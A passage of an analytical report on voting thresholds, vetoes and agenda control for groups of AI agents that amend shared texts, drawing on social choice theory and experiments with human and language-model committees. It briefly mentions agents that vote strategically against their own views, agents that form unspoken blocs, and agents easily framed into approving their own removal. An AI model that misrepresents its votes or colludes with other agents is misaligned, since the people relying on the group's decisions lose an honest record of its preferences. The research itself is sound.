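| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | no limit | any number | any number |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six does not increase the number of dimensions in which a stable text is guaranteed, but raising it from six to seven adds two. Groups of four are an exception among small groups because their simple majority is three votes, or 75 per cent, which guarantees a stable text in two dimensions. In general, once a text has n − 1 or more independent dimensions, only unanimity guarantees stability.

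Twenty disputed clauses could form a single dimension of disagreement. If every agent that wants longer retention also wants longer notice in the same proportion, the agents' ideal texts all lie on one line, and the median ideal still beats every alternative under simple majority. But a designer can't assume this in advance, and two clauses that look separate may conflict only for certain agents.

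The guarantee also has a drawback. In the log dispute, any seven agents include at least one from each bloc, so a draft passes only if it benefits all three blocs. Every text inside the triangle formed by the three ideals is therefore stable, including bloc 2's ideal of 70/40, even though the six other agents would agree to replace it.

Greenberg's thresholds cover even the most awkward arrangement of ideals. Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a threshold of 64 per cent is enough, however many dimensions there are, if agents prefer the text nearer to their ideal and the ideals are spread smoothly enough. Their original condition is that the density of ideals is concave, which rules out separate clusters with a gap between them. It also treats the group as large enough for a continuous density to describe it. The share needed with m dimensions is at most

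1 − (m/(m + 1))ᵐ.

Caplin and Nalebuff's threshold is 50 per cent for one dimension, 55.6 for two and 61.4 for ten, and it never exceeds 63.2. Greenberg's condition for ten dimensions requires more than 90.9 per cent. In Caplin and Nalebuff's model, the stable text is the average of the agents' ideals. A straight cut separates the agents who prefer a rival text from those who prefer the average, and the smooth spread of ideals limits how many can be on the rival's side. If the ideals fill a triangle evenly, a line through its balance point leaves at most five ninths of them on either side.

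The three blocs violate the assumption because all nine ideals sit at three separate points. Six of nine votes is nearly 67 per cent, so the cycle continues even under a 64 per cent threshold. AI agents could easily form such clusters if several copies of a model share each department's instructions. That threshold is therefore a poor default for small groups of agents, although it may suit a large and varied population.

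### Cycles inside a single model

Greenberg's and Nakamura's results assume that no agent's own preferences form a cycle. A language model may violate this assumption when asked to choose between pairs, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such answers to a mixture of orderings, each consistent on its own. For example, one might rank the items A, B, C and another B, C, A. If the model follows the first when comparing A with B and the second when comparing C with A, its answers form a cycle. The paper's statistical model can recover the separate orderings from the mixed answers.

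If individual agents give cyclic answers, a group's votes could form a cycle even under a unanimity rule. If nine copies of a model all gave the same cyclic answers, each draft would lose to another by nine votes to zero. A designer could ask each agent to rank all the drafts and have software derive its votes from that ranking. Each agent's votes would then be consistent within a round, though the agent might still rank the drafts differently the next time.

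It is not yet known whether groups of language-model agents cycle when they vote on drafts. Niranjani and colleagues, Rehm, and Akkil and colleagues recorded votes on individual proposals against the rules in force. To find a cycle, an experimenter would need votes on every pair among at least three drafts. The experimenter should also check whether the agents approve nearly everything, as those in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town did. Such agents might approve replacing A with B and later approve replacing B with A, which would return the text to its earlier version even though the votes were little evidence of how any agent ranked the drafts.

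### Voting on each clause separately

Groups can avoid comparing whole texts by voting on one clause at a time, but consistent agents can then adopt an inconsistent text. Suppose three agents vote on these clauses by simple majority:

| Clause | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every incident to the affected customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attach the full log to every report to a customer | Yes | No | Yes |
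| Never send a full log outside the company | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two of these clauses are compatible, and each agent supports a different pair, so all three clauses pass by two votes to one. Once an incident occurs, the company cannot comply with all three. A two-thirds threshold gives the same result, because two out of three votes meets it.

Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups combine views on logically connected statements. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, work out which thresholds rule out contradictions. They consider minimal contradictory sets, meaning sets of clauses that become consistent as soon as any one clause is removed. If the largest such set has k clauses, a uniform threshold prevents contradictions exactly when

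q > n(k − 1)/k.

If the largest set has three clauses, three agents need unanimity and nine agents need seven votes. If it has five, nine agents need eight votes. If k clauses that cannot all hold together each get more than (k − 1)/k of the votes from n agents, fewer than n/k agents reject any one clause. The rejections then total fewer than n, so at least one agent must have accepted all k clauses, and that agent would be contradicting itself.

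A cycle is a special case of contradiction. The three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" cannot all be true, so the same threshold applies to three drafts as to three conflicting clauses. Dietrich and List use this connection to derive an older result about supermajorities and cycles from their own.

Thresholds can also differ from clause to clause. For n agents, the thresholds in a minimal contradictory set of k clauses must add up to more than n(k − 1). With nine agents and three clauses, the total must be at least 19, so the group could require five votes for each reporting clause and nine for the ban on sending logs outside. This keeps the reporting clauses easy to adopt but makes the ban very hard to pass. Checking a set of thresholds takes little computation, since the number of conditions depends on the clauses and not on the number of agents.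 Someone still has to identify every contradictory set, which is much harder in ordinary prose than in formal logic.

A group can avoid contradictions and still fail to accept what follows from its own decisions. For example, seven of nine agents might vote to report every incident and seven to attach a log to every report, but only five might vote for both. A separate clause saying that the company sends a log after every incident could then get only five votes and fail, even though the two adopted clauses imply it. When clauses are linked this way, unanimity is the only uniform threshold that rules out such gaps.

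Abstentions undermine the guarantee further. Christoff and Grossi define their thresholds as shares of the agents that do not abstain. Suppose each of the three agents votes yes on a different clause and abstains on the other two. Every clause has unanimous support among the votes cast, so all three pass even if they contradict one another. A threshold can reliably prevent contradictions only if it is a share of all agents, or if agents must vote on every clause. Niranjani and colleagues used neither safeguard in their experiment.

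### Order and whole-text votes

A group can avoid contradictions at any threshold by voting on clauses one at a time and barring any that conflict with those it has already adopted. The outcome then depends on the voting order. In the example, if the reporting clause and the log clause come first, both pass and the group never votes on the ban on sending logs outside. If the ban comes first and the reporting clause second, those two pass and the log clause is barred.

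This gives agents a reason to misrepresent their views. Suppose agent 3 cares most about the ban, which comes last. If it votes against attaching logs, a clause it supports, that clause fails and the ban can pass. Dietrich and List show that the threshold that prevents contradictions also prevents a clause from being adopted under one voting order and its opposite under another. But if the clauses are linked like these, making the order irrelevant in every respect requires unanimity.

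In one example, a government must decide whether another country has weapons of mass destruction and whether to take action. Its three members also vote on the principle that action is justified if and only if the weapons exist. If they vote on the facts and the principle first, they conclude that there are no weapons and that they should not act. If they vote on action and the principle first, they decide to act and then infer that the weapons exist. AI agents that vote on both findings and rules could make the same mistake of inferring facts from a policy they have already chosen, so it makes sense to settle factual questions before the policies that depend on them.

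If majority voting has already produced a contradiction, the group can look for the consistent texts that stay closest to the majority's views. *The Condorcet set* takes this approach and argues against dismissing majority rule just because it doesn't identify a single best outcome. The incident example has three such texts, each dropping one clause, and the group needs another rule to choose among them.

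Voting on the whole text prevents the group from assembling a contradictory text that no agent supports. It also lets agents trade a loss on one clause for a gain on another. In the dispute over retention and notice, 40/40 is stable if each draft may change only one number, because blocs 1 and 3 oppose any change to retention and blocs 1 and 2 oppose any change to notice. Letting a draft change both numbers allows blocs 2 and 3 to exchange concessions and pass 65/65, but it also makes the cycle possible.

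A package can also fail even when every part has majority support. Miller observes that any two majorities must share members, but that there may well be no single majority whose members agree on all the issues. Suppose three compatible clauses attract the same pattern of votes as in the table. Each passes separately, but if each agent dislikes one of the clauses enough to prefer the fallback to the package, the package gets no votes.

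A reasonable compromise is to amend clause by clause and then hold a final vote between the completed text and the fallback. The final vote lets agents reject a contradictory text if they notice the contradiction. Rehm's agents had some help noticing because their laws were programs that a checker could run before the vote. Rules in prose would need a separate review, and a language model reviewing them could miss conflicts that arise only in unusual cases.

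### Cycles as protection for minorities

Greenberg's and Nakamura's conditions are meant to rule out instability, but McGann (2004) argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* that instability can be an advantage. He says simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule because it gives that minority the best chance of overturning an unfavourable outcome. Under a higher threshold, the minority would need more allies to do so. He concludes that there is no need to choose between political equality and minority protection.

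The effect is clearest when the blocs differ in size. Suppose the nine agents split into blocs of four, three and two that disagree about two numbers, and each bloc's preferred pair of values, plotted as a point, is one corner of a triangle.

| Votes needed | Blocs whose agreement is enough | Stable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two | None |
| 6 | The bloc of four with either other bloc | The ideal of the bloc of four |
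| 7 | The blocs of four and three | Texts on the line between their ideals |
| 8 or 9 | All three | Every text in the triangle |

Under simple majority, the smallest bloc is as useful an ally as either of the others. If the two larger blocs pass a text against it, it can offer either of them a better deal. With a six-vote threshold, no text can pass without the largest bloc, and the text that bloc prefers most becomes the only stable one. At seven votes, the smallest bloc can neither block a draft nor provide votes that the others need. At eight it gains a veto, but the veto protects it only from changes that are worse for it than the fallback. If the fallback is bad for the smallest bloc, another bloc can use its own veto to keep the fallback in place.

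A majority that expects to lose its partners also has a reason not to exploit its advantage fully, since the minority may be in the next winning coalition. This restraint depends on blocs being willing to change partners and on disputes having more than one dimension. A permanent bloc of five out of nine agents could win every majority vote and would not need to compromise. Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions might form such a bloc without explicitly agreeing to.

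McGann's argument also depends on the losers being able to vote again. An agent expelled from Rehm's fishery could not vote to overturn the law that removed it. Even losers who keep their votes cannot reverse some decisions, such as the deletion of logs. For decisions like these, a higher threshold provides protection that a later change of coalition cannot.

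## What a veto held by one party does

Giving one agent a veto can protect it from decisions it could never reverse, and doesn't require raising the voting threshold for everybody. How much the veto protects its holder, and which agents it leaves worse off, depends on where the holder's ideal text lies relative to the fallback and the other agents' ideals.

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of institutions on this idea. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. He wanted to compare presidential with parliamentary systems, and one-chamber with two-chamber legislatures, by how much room each leaves for changing policy. He used the size of the winset to measure that room. With k veto holders, the winset is an overlap:

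winset = W(q) ∩ A(1) ∩ … ∩ A(k).

W(q) is the set of drafts with at least q supporters, A(i) is the set of drafts that veto holder i prefers to the fallback, and ∩ denotes intersection. If only veto holders decide, W(q) is omitted.

In the retention dispute under simple majority, 49 whole-day drafts can pass without a veto. Giving the 60-day agent a veto cuts that number to 9, because it prefers only periods between 55 and 65 days. The 20-day agent prefers every period that a majority would accept, so its veto changes nothing. The 70-day agent's veto blocks every draft, because that agent wants a longer period, which no majority supports.

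| Rule | Periods that can replace 65 days | Periods that nothing can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes | between 15 and 65 | 40 |
| Four votes, veto for the 20-day agent | between 15 and 65 | 20 to 40 |
| Four votes, veto for the 60-day agent | between 55 and 65 | 40 to 60 |
| Four votes, veto for the 70-day agent | none | 40 to 70 |
| Unanimity | none | 10 to 70 |

The last column shows the core, which runs from the median ideal to the veto holder's ideal. The 20-day agent's veto is therefore harmless only while the fallback is long. If the fallback were 30 days, four agents would want a longer period and the 20-day agent could block the change.

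With the fallback at 65 days, a veto for the 60-day agent has the same effect as a six-vote rule. If the fallback were 15 days, a six-vote rule would allow only periods between 15 and 25 days, whereas the veto would allow anything between 15 and 65. Under the veto, the agents at 40, 50, 60 and 70 could adopt 60 days. The 60-day agent could then block every shorter period, even though five of the seven agents would rather have 50. A veto holder can therefore keep its ideal text in force indefinitely once the group has adopted it.

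### Vetoes that change nothing

Under simple majority with an odd number of agents and one number in dispute, a veto for the median agent never matters, because no draft can pass without that agent's support. A veto can also be redundant because of vetoes other agents hold. If the 10-day and 70-day agents both hold vetoes, any draft they both prefer also suits every agent between them. Those two vetoes therefore have the same effect as requiring unanimity, so adding five more vetoes would change nothing.

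If an agent's ideal text lies among those of the existing veto holders, giving that agent a veto doesn't block any draft they all prefer to the fallback. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption and proves it for any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the perpendicular bisector of the line from the fallback to the draft separates the agents who prefer the draft from those who prefer the fallback. If all the existing veto holders prefer the draft, their ideals are all on its side of the bisector. Any ideal that lies among theirs is on that side too, so the new veto holder also prefers the draft.

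The proof assumes that all agents measure distance in the same way. Suppose two veto holders want retention and notice periods of 40/40 and 70/40 days, and a third wants 55/40. A draft of 62/55 is closer to what each of the first two wants than a fallback of 85/50. But if the third agent cares only about notice, it will veto the draft, because 55 days is further from its preferred 40 than 50 is. Before removing an agent's veto because its position lies between the others, a designer should check that it weighs the issues similarly to them.

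Absorption also assumes that agents vote reliably. If five copies of a model with the same instructions each hold a veto, they should block no more drafts than one copy would. But if each copy mistakenly rejects a good draft 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the five will block it about 23 per cent of the time.

### Number, distance and unity

Adding a veto holder can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Tsebelis uses the European Union to illustrate the effect of removing vetoes. The Single European Act, signed in the mid-1980s, replaced the governments' customary vetoes with qualified majority voting in many areas, and hundreds of pieces of single-market legislation followed. The case fits the theory, although the governments had also agreed on the single market as a goal.

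Tsebelis argues that policy is more stable when veto holders are further apart. If the agents at 10 and 50 days hold vetoes, no fallback from 10 to 50 can be replaced. Moving the second veto to the agent at 70 days extends this protected range to 70. The wider pair protects more here because its range contains the narrower pair's range. When it doesn't, the wider pair can allow more change. With the fallback at 65 days, vetoes for the agents at 10 and 50 allow any period between 35 and 65, while vetoes for the agents at 50 and 60, which are much closer together, allow only periods between 55 and 65. When the fallback is above all the holders' ideals, the holder nearest to it sets the limit.

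A veto holder can also be a group, such as a legislative chamber or a department with several agents. If the group decides by simple majority, Tsebelis finds that change is harder when its members are more united. A single agent whose ideal is 49/49 would veto any change to a 49/49 policy. The three blocs from the dispute over retention and notice are centred near the same point, but shifting majorities among them would accept some changes of up to about 18 days.

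Under a stricter internal rule, unity has the opposite effect and makes the party accept more drafts. Suppose three agents share one veto and approve a draft only if all three agree, and each accepts any period within five days of the one it wants. If they all want 60 days, they will accept any period between 55 and 65 days, but if they want 50, 60 and 70 days, no period will satisfy all three.

### Vetoes the rules do not mention

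A stable coalition can give its members vetoes that no rule grants. Suppose the agents at 40, 50, 60 and 70 days promise to support only drafts that all four prefer to the 65-day fallback. The other three agents cannot pass anything alone, so each coalition member can block any change. The fallback stays in place because the 70-day agent objects to every shorter period.

An agent that rejects every draft has a smaller effect. If the 10-day agent does this, a draft needs four of the other six votes, which amounts to a two-thirds rule. The 50-day agent's vote becomes necessary, and the winset shrinks from 15–65 to 35–65. Tsebelis makes the same calculation for parties that refuse to support any government.

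These informal vetoes make the theory hard to test. It predicts that the United States should pass fewer important laws when different parties control Congress and the presidency, but the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster, which lets senators prolong debate unless 60 of 100 vote to end it, already gives the minority party a veto in most years. This is plausible, but an analyst who can add vetoes after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern. Tsebelis also concedes that a coalition party may let a policy it dislikes pass to avoid a government crisis.

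With AI agents, the more basic doubt is whether the holder will use its veto, since one sentence of framing could lead Rehm's agents to approve their own removal. But in a bargaining game that required unanimity, described in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), agents voted against all 83 offers that would have reduced their own group's points. A designer should therefore test whether a veto holder rejects drafts that clearly harm its interests before relying on its veto for protection.

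### Overrides, delays and separate veto ballots

An override lets a larger majority defeat a veto. Suppose the 60-day agent holds a veto but any five agents can override it. A draft then passes with either four votes including the 60-day agent's or five votes without it. The winset becomes 35–65 instead of 55–65 because the 50-day agent now sets the limit. The winset would also be 35–65 with this override if the 70-day agent held the veto, whereas without the override that agent's veto would block every draft.

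This arrangement is more permissive than a plain five-vote rule because a draft with four votes can pass if the holder consents. For example, if the 20-day agent holds the veto, it will let through a 16-day draft that only four agents support. The override also limits the veto's protection. If either the 60-day or the 70-day agent holds the veto, the core contains only periods from 40 to 50 days.

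The US Congress can override a presidential veto with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. From 1789 through 1992, it overrode 104 of 1,448 regular vetoes, or about 7 per cent. This figure does not measure the veto's full influence, since Congress may drop or rewrite a bill when it expects a veto.

A delaying veto postpones a draft without defeating it. The UK's House of Lords, for example, can hold up most bills for about a year. If agents care only about how long logs are kept under the final text, a 30-day delay does not change which retention periods can eventually pass. But if a draft would preserve logs that the company is due to delete in ten days, a 30-day delay has the same effect on those logs as an absolute veto, because they would be deleted before the draft could pass.

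A ballot can also separate a veto from an ordinary no vote. An agent with a mild objection can then vote no and accept being outvoted, saving its veto for drafts it cannot tolerate. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared majority rule with veto power against unanimity in a laboratory experiment where voters had to pool information. Majority rule with veto power performed better, but how the experimenters framed the veto significantly affected the outcome. Other designs limit vetoes, for instance by giving groups blocking power in proportion to their size.

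### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council combines a high voting threshold with vetoes for specific members. It has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A resolution on a substantive matter needs nine yes votes and fails if any permanent member votes no. Seven elected members can also block a resolution by withholding their yes votes, because only eight possible yes votes remain.

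The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, is one way to compare the members' power. It is based on the orders in which members could join a coalition in favour of a resolution, one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes and all the necessary consents. A member's index is the share of possible orders in which it is pivotal.

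An elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members have already joined. There are C(9,3) ways to choose those three, 8! ways to order the eight members who joined earlier, and 6! ways to order the six who join later. The elected member's index is therefore

C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019.

The ten elected members together have about 0.019. The permanent members split the remainder equally, so each has about 0.196, roughly 105 times an elected member's share.

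That ratio depends on treating every order of joining as equally likely. The Banzhaf index instead counts the winning coalitions in which a member could defeat the resolution by leaving. A permanent member could do so in all 848 winning coalitions, and a given elected member in 84. When these counts are scaled so that all members' shares add up to one, a permanent member has about 0.167 and an elected member about 0.017, which makes a permanent member only about ten times as powerful on this measure.

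Neither index depends on what members want. In the seven-agent group, one veto under simple majority gives its holder a Shapley–Shubik index of 4/7 and each other agent 1/14. The holder scores 4/7 whether its ideal is 20, 60 or 70 days, even though those three vetoes have different effects on the 65-day fallback. The indices are useful for judging a rule before anyone knows what the disputes will be, but a designer needs to know the agents' ideals to predict what will happen to a particular draft.

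Both calculations also treat each member as voting either yes or no. In practice, a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass. Under the same rule, if an AI veto holder timed out, a draft it would have vetoed could pass. Requiring the agent's yes vote would prevent this, but a timeout would then block the draft.

At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the UN, delegates from smaller countries feared that a veto would let the permanent members impose their own preferences. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, cites this fear as a reason to study what veto holders gain.

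### Human committees in the laboratory

In most laboratory studies of vetoes, committees divide money. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared three-member committees with and without a veto holder. If a proposal failed, the money shrank and bargaining continued. *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games* puts the loss at 50 per cent in urgent committees and 5 per cent in non-urgent ones.

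A standard bargaining model shows why the cost of delay matters. Suppose each member is equally likely to propose, and a proposal needs the veto holder and one other member. A proposer offers its partner just what that partner could expect by waiting for the next round. If a fraction δ of the money remains after a failed vote, the veto holder's expected share is

(2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ).

The veto holder expects 43 per cent of the money when delay destroys half of it, and 84 per cent when delay destroys only a twentieth. If no one has a veto, each member expects a third. Smaller losses from delay help the veto holder because it loses little by waiting and the others cannot reach an agreement without it. In Winter's (1994) theoretical analysis, *Voting And Vetoing*, members without a veto get nothing in equilibrium.

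In laboratory experiments, veto holders had an advantage, but a smaller one than the theory predicted. Committees with a veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus, and members without a veto were more willing to compromise than veto holders. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this research, delays were most common when delay carried little penalty, mainly because proposers without a veto could not get their offers accepted immediately. Veto holders who proposed took larger shares than other proposers, though less than the model predicted. When experimenters separated the power to veto from the power to propose, the veto was more valuable.

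Those committees stopped once they agreed, but a group with a standing text can amend it repeatedly. Nunnari studied this situation with 96 students in committees of three, each with one permanent veto holder. In every round, a committee divided 60 units, worth two dollars. A randomly selected member proposed a division, which passed if the veto holder and at least one other member voted for it. Each round's result became the next round's fallback. The chance of another round was either one half or three quarters, and the higher chance gave members more reason to think ahead.

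Nunnari's model has an equilibrium in which the veto holder eventually gets almost everything. The veto holder may accept a smaller share at first if that leaves another member with so little that a small share will win that member's vote later. In the experiment, the veto holder's average share rose over time, but more slowly in committees whose games were expected to last longer. Once the veto holder held at least 40 of the 60 units, it stayed above that level in the next round 97 or 98 per cent of the time, depending on the treatment.

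The committees were fairer than the model predicted in one respect. The model predicted that divisions giving everyone at least 15 units would collapse immediately, but they survived 80 per cent of the time in the longer games and 55 per cent in the shorter ones. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* may explain why. In its model, patient non-veto members who start with large shares can protect each other from losing everything.

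Money is easier to divide than a policy, so these figures do not predict how much a veto would benefit its holder in a drafting group. The retention example suggests that the gradual shift towards the holder could still happen there, since the 60-day agent could block the reversal of any gain the group had adopted. Vetoes may also discourage experiments. Anesi and Bowen's *Policy Experimentation in Committees* analyses committees that choose repeatedly between a safe policy and a risky reform. Even small transfers between members can support the best amount of experimentation if nobody holds a veto, but the transfers must be large enough if somebody does. This is similar to Wicksell's case for combining unanimity with compensation.

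### Negotiation games with two vetoes

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a game for language-model agents in which two of the six parties each hold a veto. The parties negotiate over a construction project with five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum acceptable total. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and the party that provides its budget. In the basic game, 55 deals meet this condition, but only 12 meet the minimums of all six parties.

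After 24 rounds of discussion, the proposer named a final deal. GPT-4 agents reached an acceptable deal in 81 per cent of games and one that suited all six parties in 33 per cent. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 20 and 8 per cent. Software judged the final deal by comparing its scores with the parties' minimums, and the agents did not vote on it. The game therefore tested whether the proposer could find a deal that the veto holders ought to accept, not whether they would use their vetoes.

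When the experimenters told the proposer to be greedy, GPT-4's success rate fell to 27 per cent. A greedy party without a veto reduced it only to 57 per cent. The proposer held a veto and also chose the final deal, so the gap can't be attributed to the veto alone. A greedy budget provider would have been a better test, since that party held a veto but didn't choose the final deal.

These models are now several generations old, and a follow-up study found that their scores had quickly become outdated. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested two open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models reached acceptable deals in 90 and 95 per cent of basic games, and deals that suited everyone in 65 and 55 per cent. A simple program that adjusted each proposal until the current party reached its minimum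 found acceptable deals in 63 per cent of games and deals that suited all six parties in 47 per cent, beating GPT-4 on the second measure.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found problems in the original scoring. The software lowered the proposer's minimum by ten points in every game, so more deals counted as acceptable. If the proposer's final answer was unreadable, the software used an earlier deal. A greedy proposer still reduced success in the follow-up, from 85 to 50 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B and from 55 to 45 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But a greedy party without a veto was associated with more agreements with both models. Each setting had only 20 games, so the drop for GPT-4o mini amounts to two games.

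### Naming a responsible agent without a veto

Giving one agent special responsibility can change a group's work even if that agent cannot block a decision. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software teams, the safety lead was responsible for the whole system's safety and could edit any file. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

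Across five Claude models, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that appointing a lead raised this score by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding the project manager's written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. They attributed about three-quarters of the lead's effect, statistically, to whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The lead alone had uneven results on two of the models.

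The experiment did not test a veto over a shared text. The nearest comparison came from teams in which a reviewer had to approve each module before its coder could finish. Requiring approval did not reliably restore safety, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either. The lead differed from the reviewers in both its assignment and its power to edit, so the results do not show which difference mattered. A direct test would make one agent in every team responsible for the whole system, and let it veto the finished work in some teams and edit it in others.

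## Who writes the draft that is put to the vote

An agent with a veto can stop a draft, but the proposer decides which draft the others vote on. The threshold and any vetoes determine which texts can pass (the winset), and the proposer picks one of them. In the retention dispute under simple majority, the proposer can pick any of 49 whole-day periods, from 16 days to 64.

### One draft, take it or leave it

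Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed votes in which one party controls the ballot. Their typical proposer is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and must put it to a local referendum. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law sets in advance. Nobody else can offer an alternative, so voters who want a moderate budget must choose between the proposal and the fallback. The superintendent knows their preferences and proposes the largest budget that a majority would accept over the fallback.

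In the retention dispute, an agent with the same power would propose the period closest to its ideal among those that would pass. The table shows the resulting period in days.

| Proposer's ideal | 4 votes needed | 5 votes | 6 votes | 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 36 | 56 | 65 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 56 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 70 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The 10-day agent gets just over 15 days if four votes are required, just over 35 if five are, and just over 55 if six are. Under unanimity nothing can pass, so the period stays at 65 days. Sole control of the ballot also gives an agent a veto, because it can propose nothing. The 70-day agent can never get a longer period, but it can use this veto to keep 65 days in force, even though six of the seven agents want a shorter one.

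Who proposes matters less as the threshold rises. Depending on the proposer, the result can be from 16 to 65 days when four votes are needed, but only from 56 to 65 when six are needed. A designer who can't avoid giving one agent control of the ballot has a reason to prefer a higher threshold, though the result will then stay closer to the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal's main finding is that a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. Suppose the 10-day agent proposes under simple majority. It can get 36 days if the fallback is 45, 26 if the fallback is 55, and 16 if the fallback is 65. Each of these results is only one day closer than the fallback to the ideal of the 40-day agent, whose vote is decisive. With a fallback of 75 days, the proposer gets its ideal of 10.

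They conclude from this that if rejecting a budget means having no public service at all, most voters may be better off when the proposer can impose some tax without their consent, because that makes rejection less of a threat. Likewise, five of the seven agents would get a result closer to their ideals if the fallback were 45 days instead of 65, even with the same 10-day proposer.

In practice, a fallback can be an accident of history. Oregon school boards needed voters' approval only above a statutory amount, which grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. This amount varied widely between districts and did not depend on current spending, so Romer and Rosenthal suggested comparing districts to test their model. The designer of a group of AI agents can instead choose a tolerable fallback before deciding which agent will propose.

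The model covers a single vote. Evdokimov (2022) found that raising the number of acceptances a proposer needs may let it extract more from voters. In his application to spending referendums, the expected budget may also rise if the proposer can revise its proposal. A higher threshold therefore does not reliably restrain a proposer that can try again.

### A series of drafts

The path of majority votes in McKelvey's theorem seemed to depend on voters who don't plan ahead. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that foresight may not protect them if the same proposer chooses every draft and can wait for each result before choosing the next. Their example has four policies and a proposer that ranks them W, X, Y, Z but does not vote. Three voters have these rankings:

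| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

Policy Z is in force, and there will be three votes. A majority prefers Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X. In the last round, the proposer will offer its favourite among the policies that beat the current one, so Y would replace Z, X would replace Y, and W would replace X.

Working backwards from there shows that the first vote is a choice between W and X. If Y passes, the next two rounds lead to X and then W, whereas if Y fails, the two remaining rounds end at X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, even though it is voter 1's least preferred policy. The process ends at W, although all three voters would rather have kept Z. They could have kept it if they had been able to commit to rejecting every draft.

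In general, a proposer with enough rounds gets its favourite text from any starting point if, for every other text, there is some alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that this condition almost always holds when texts vary along three or more independent dimensions. It also holds whenever drafts can include transfers, such as storage credits, and the voting threshold gives nobody a veto. With transfers and a simple majority, three rounds are enough.

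A proposer has much less scope to change the outcome when the vote is on a single number. However many rounds it had, the 10-day agent could not get the retention period below 16 days, because the agents at 40, 50, 60 and 70 would all foresee the result and prefer 16 to anything shorter. A proposer can therefore benefit from bundling a settled issue with a disputed one, even if it wants no change to the settled issue.

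The proposer's power also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues note that in earlier models without a final round, endless opportunities to reconsider severely limited the proposer. This matters for AI agents because software usually stops a discussion after a set number of rounds. In the experiments by Niranjani and colleagues and by Rehm, any agent could propose a rule, so they did not test what a single proposer could do with a series of votes.

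### Why majority rule leaves some agents out

Baron and Ferejohn (1989) objected in *Bargaining in Legislatures* that theories of voting rarely explained where drafts came from. The earlier calculation of a veto holder's share used a version of their model. In the version used here, n members divide a fixed sum and nobody has a veto. As before, each round's proposer is chosen at random, and a fraction δ of the sum's value remains after each failed vote.

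Each member can expect an average share of 1/n from a new round, so it accepts any offer of at least δ/n. If q votes are needed, the proposer pays δ/n to q − 1 partners and keeps

1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

The other n − q members get nothing. If seven agents divide 70 storage credits and each failed vote destroys a tenth of the total, the proposer must offer each partner 0.9 × 70/7 = 9 credits for its vote.

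| Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Agents left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

The proposer saves 9 credits for every vote it doesn't need. The excluded agents gain nothing in this model, but they don't lose anything either, because the fallback also gives them nothing. If the fallback does give them something, a majority can take it away. Suppose each of the seven agents holds 10 credits and there is one final vote. Under simple majority, a proposer can offer three partners 11 credits each, take everything from the other three agents and keep 37. Under unanimity, no redistribution of the 70 credits can pass, because any agent that would lose can block it.

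The solution assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, if members can reward or punish past behaviour, any division can be an equilibrium in a large enough group of patient members. In one experiment, about 90 per cent of people's votes still matched the prediction that members accept an offer worth at least as much to them as waiting.

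In the five-member committees that the survey describes, human proposers took larger shares than anyone else, but much smaller shares than the model predicts. Their advantage was greater when each proposal went straight to a vote than when another randomly selected member could amend it first. Amendments also led to larger coalitions than the rule required. A designer could therefore allow amendments to limit the proposer's power without changing the threshold.

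Private messages can instead strengthen the proposer. When members of majority-rule committees could talk before the proposal, those who could not propose competed for places in the coalition by naming the lowest share they would accept. Proposers included the members who asked for the least and kept more for themselves. Under unanimity, members talked mostly in public and about fairness, and the results became more equal. If AI agents behave similarly, giving them private channels before a majority vote would also favor the proposer.

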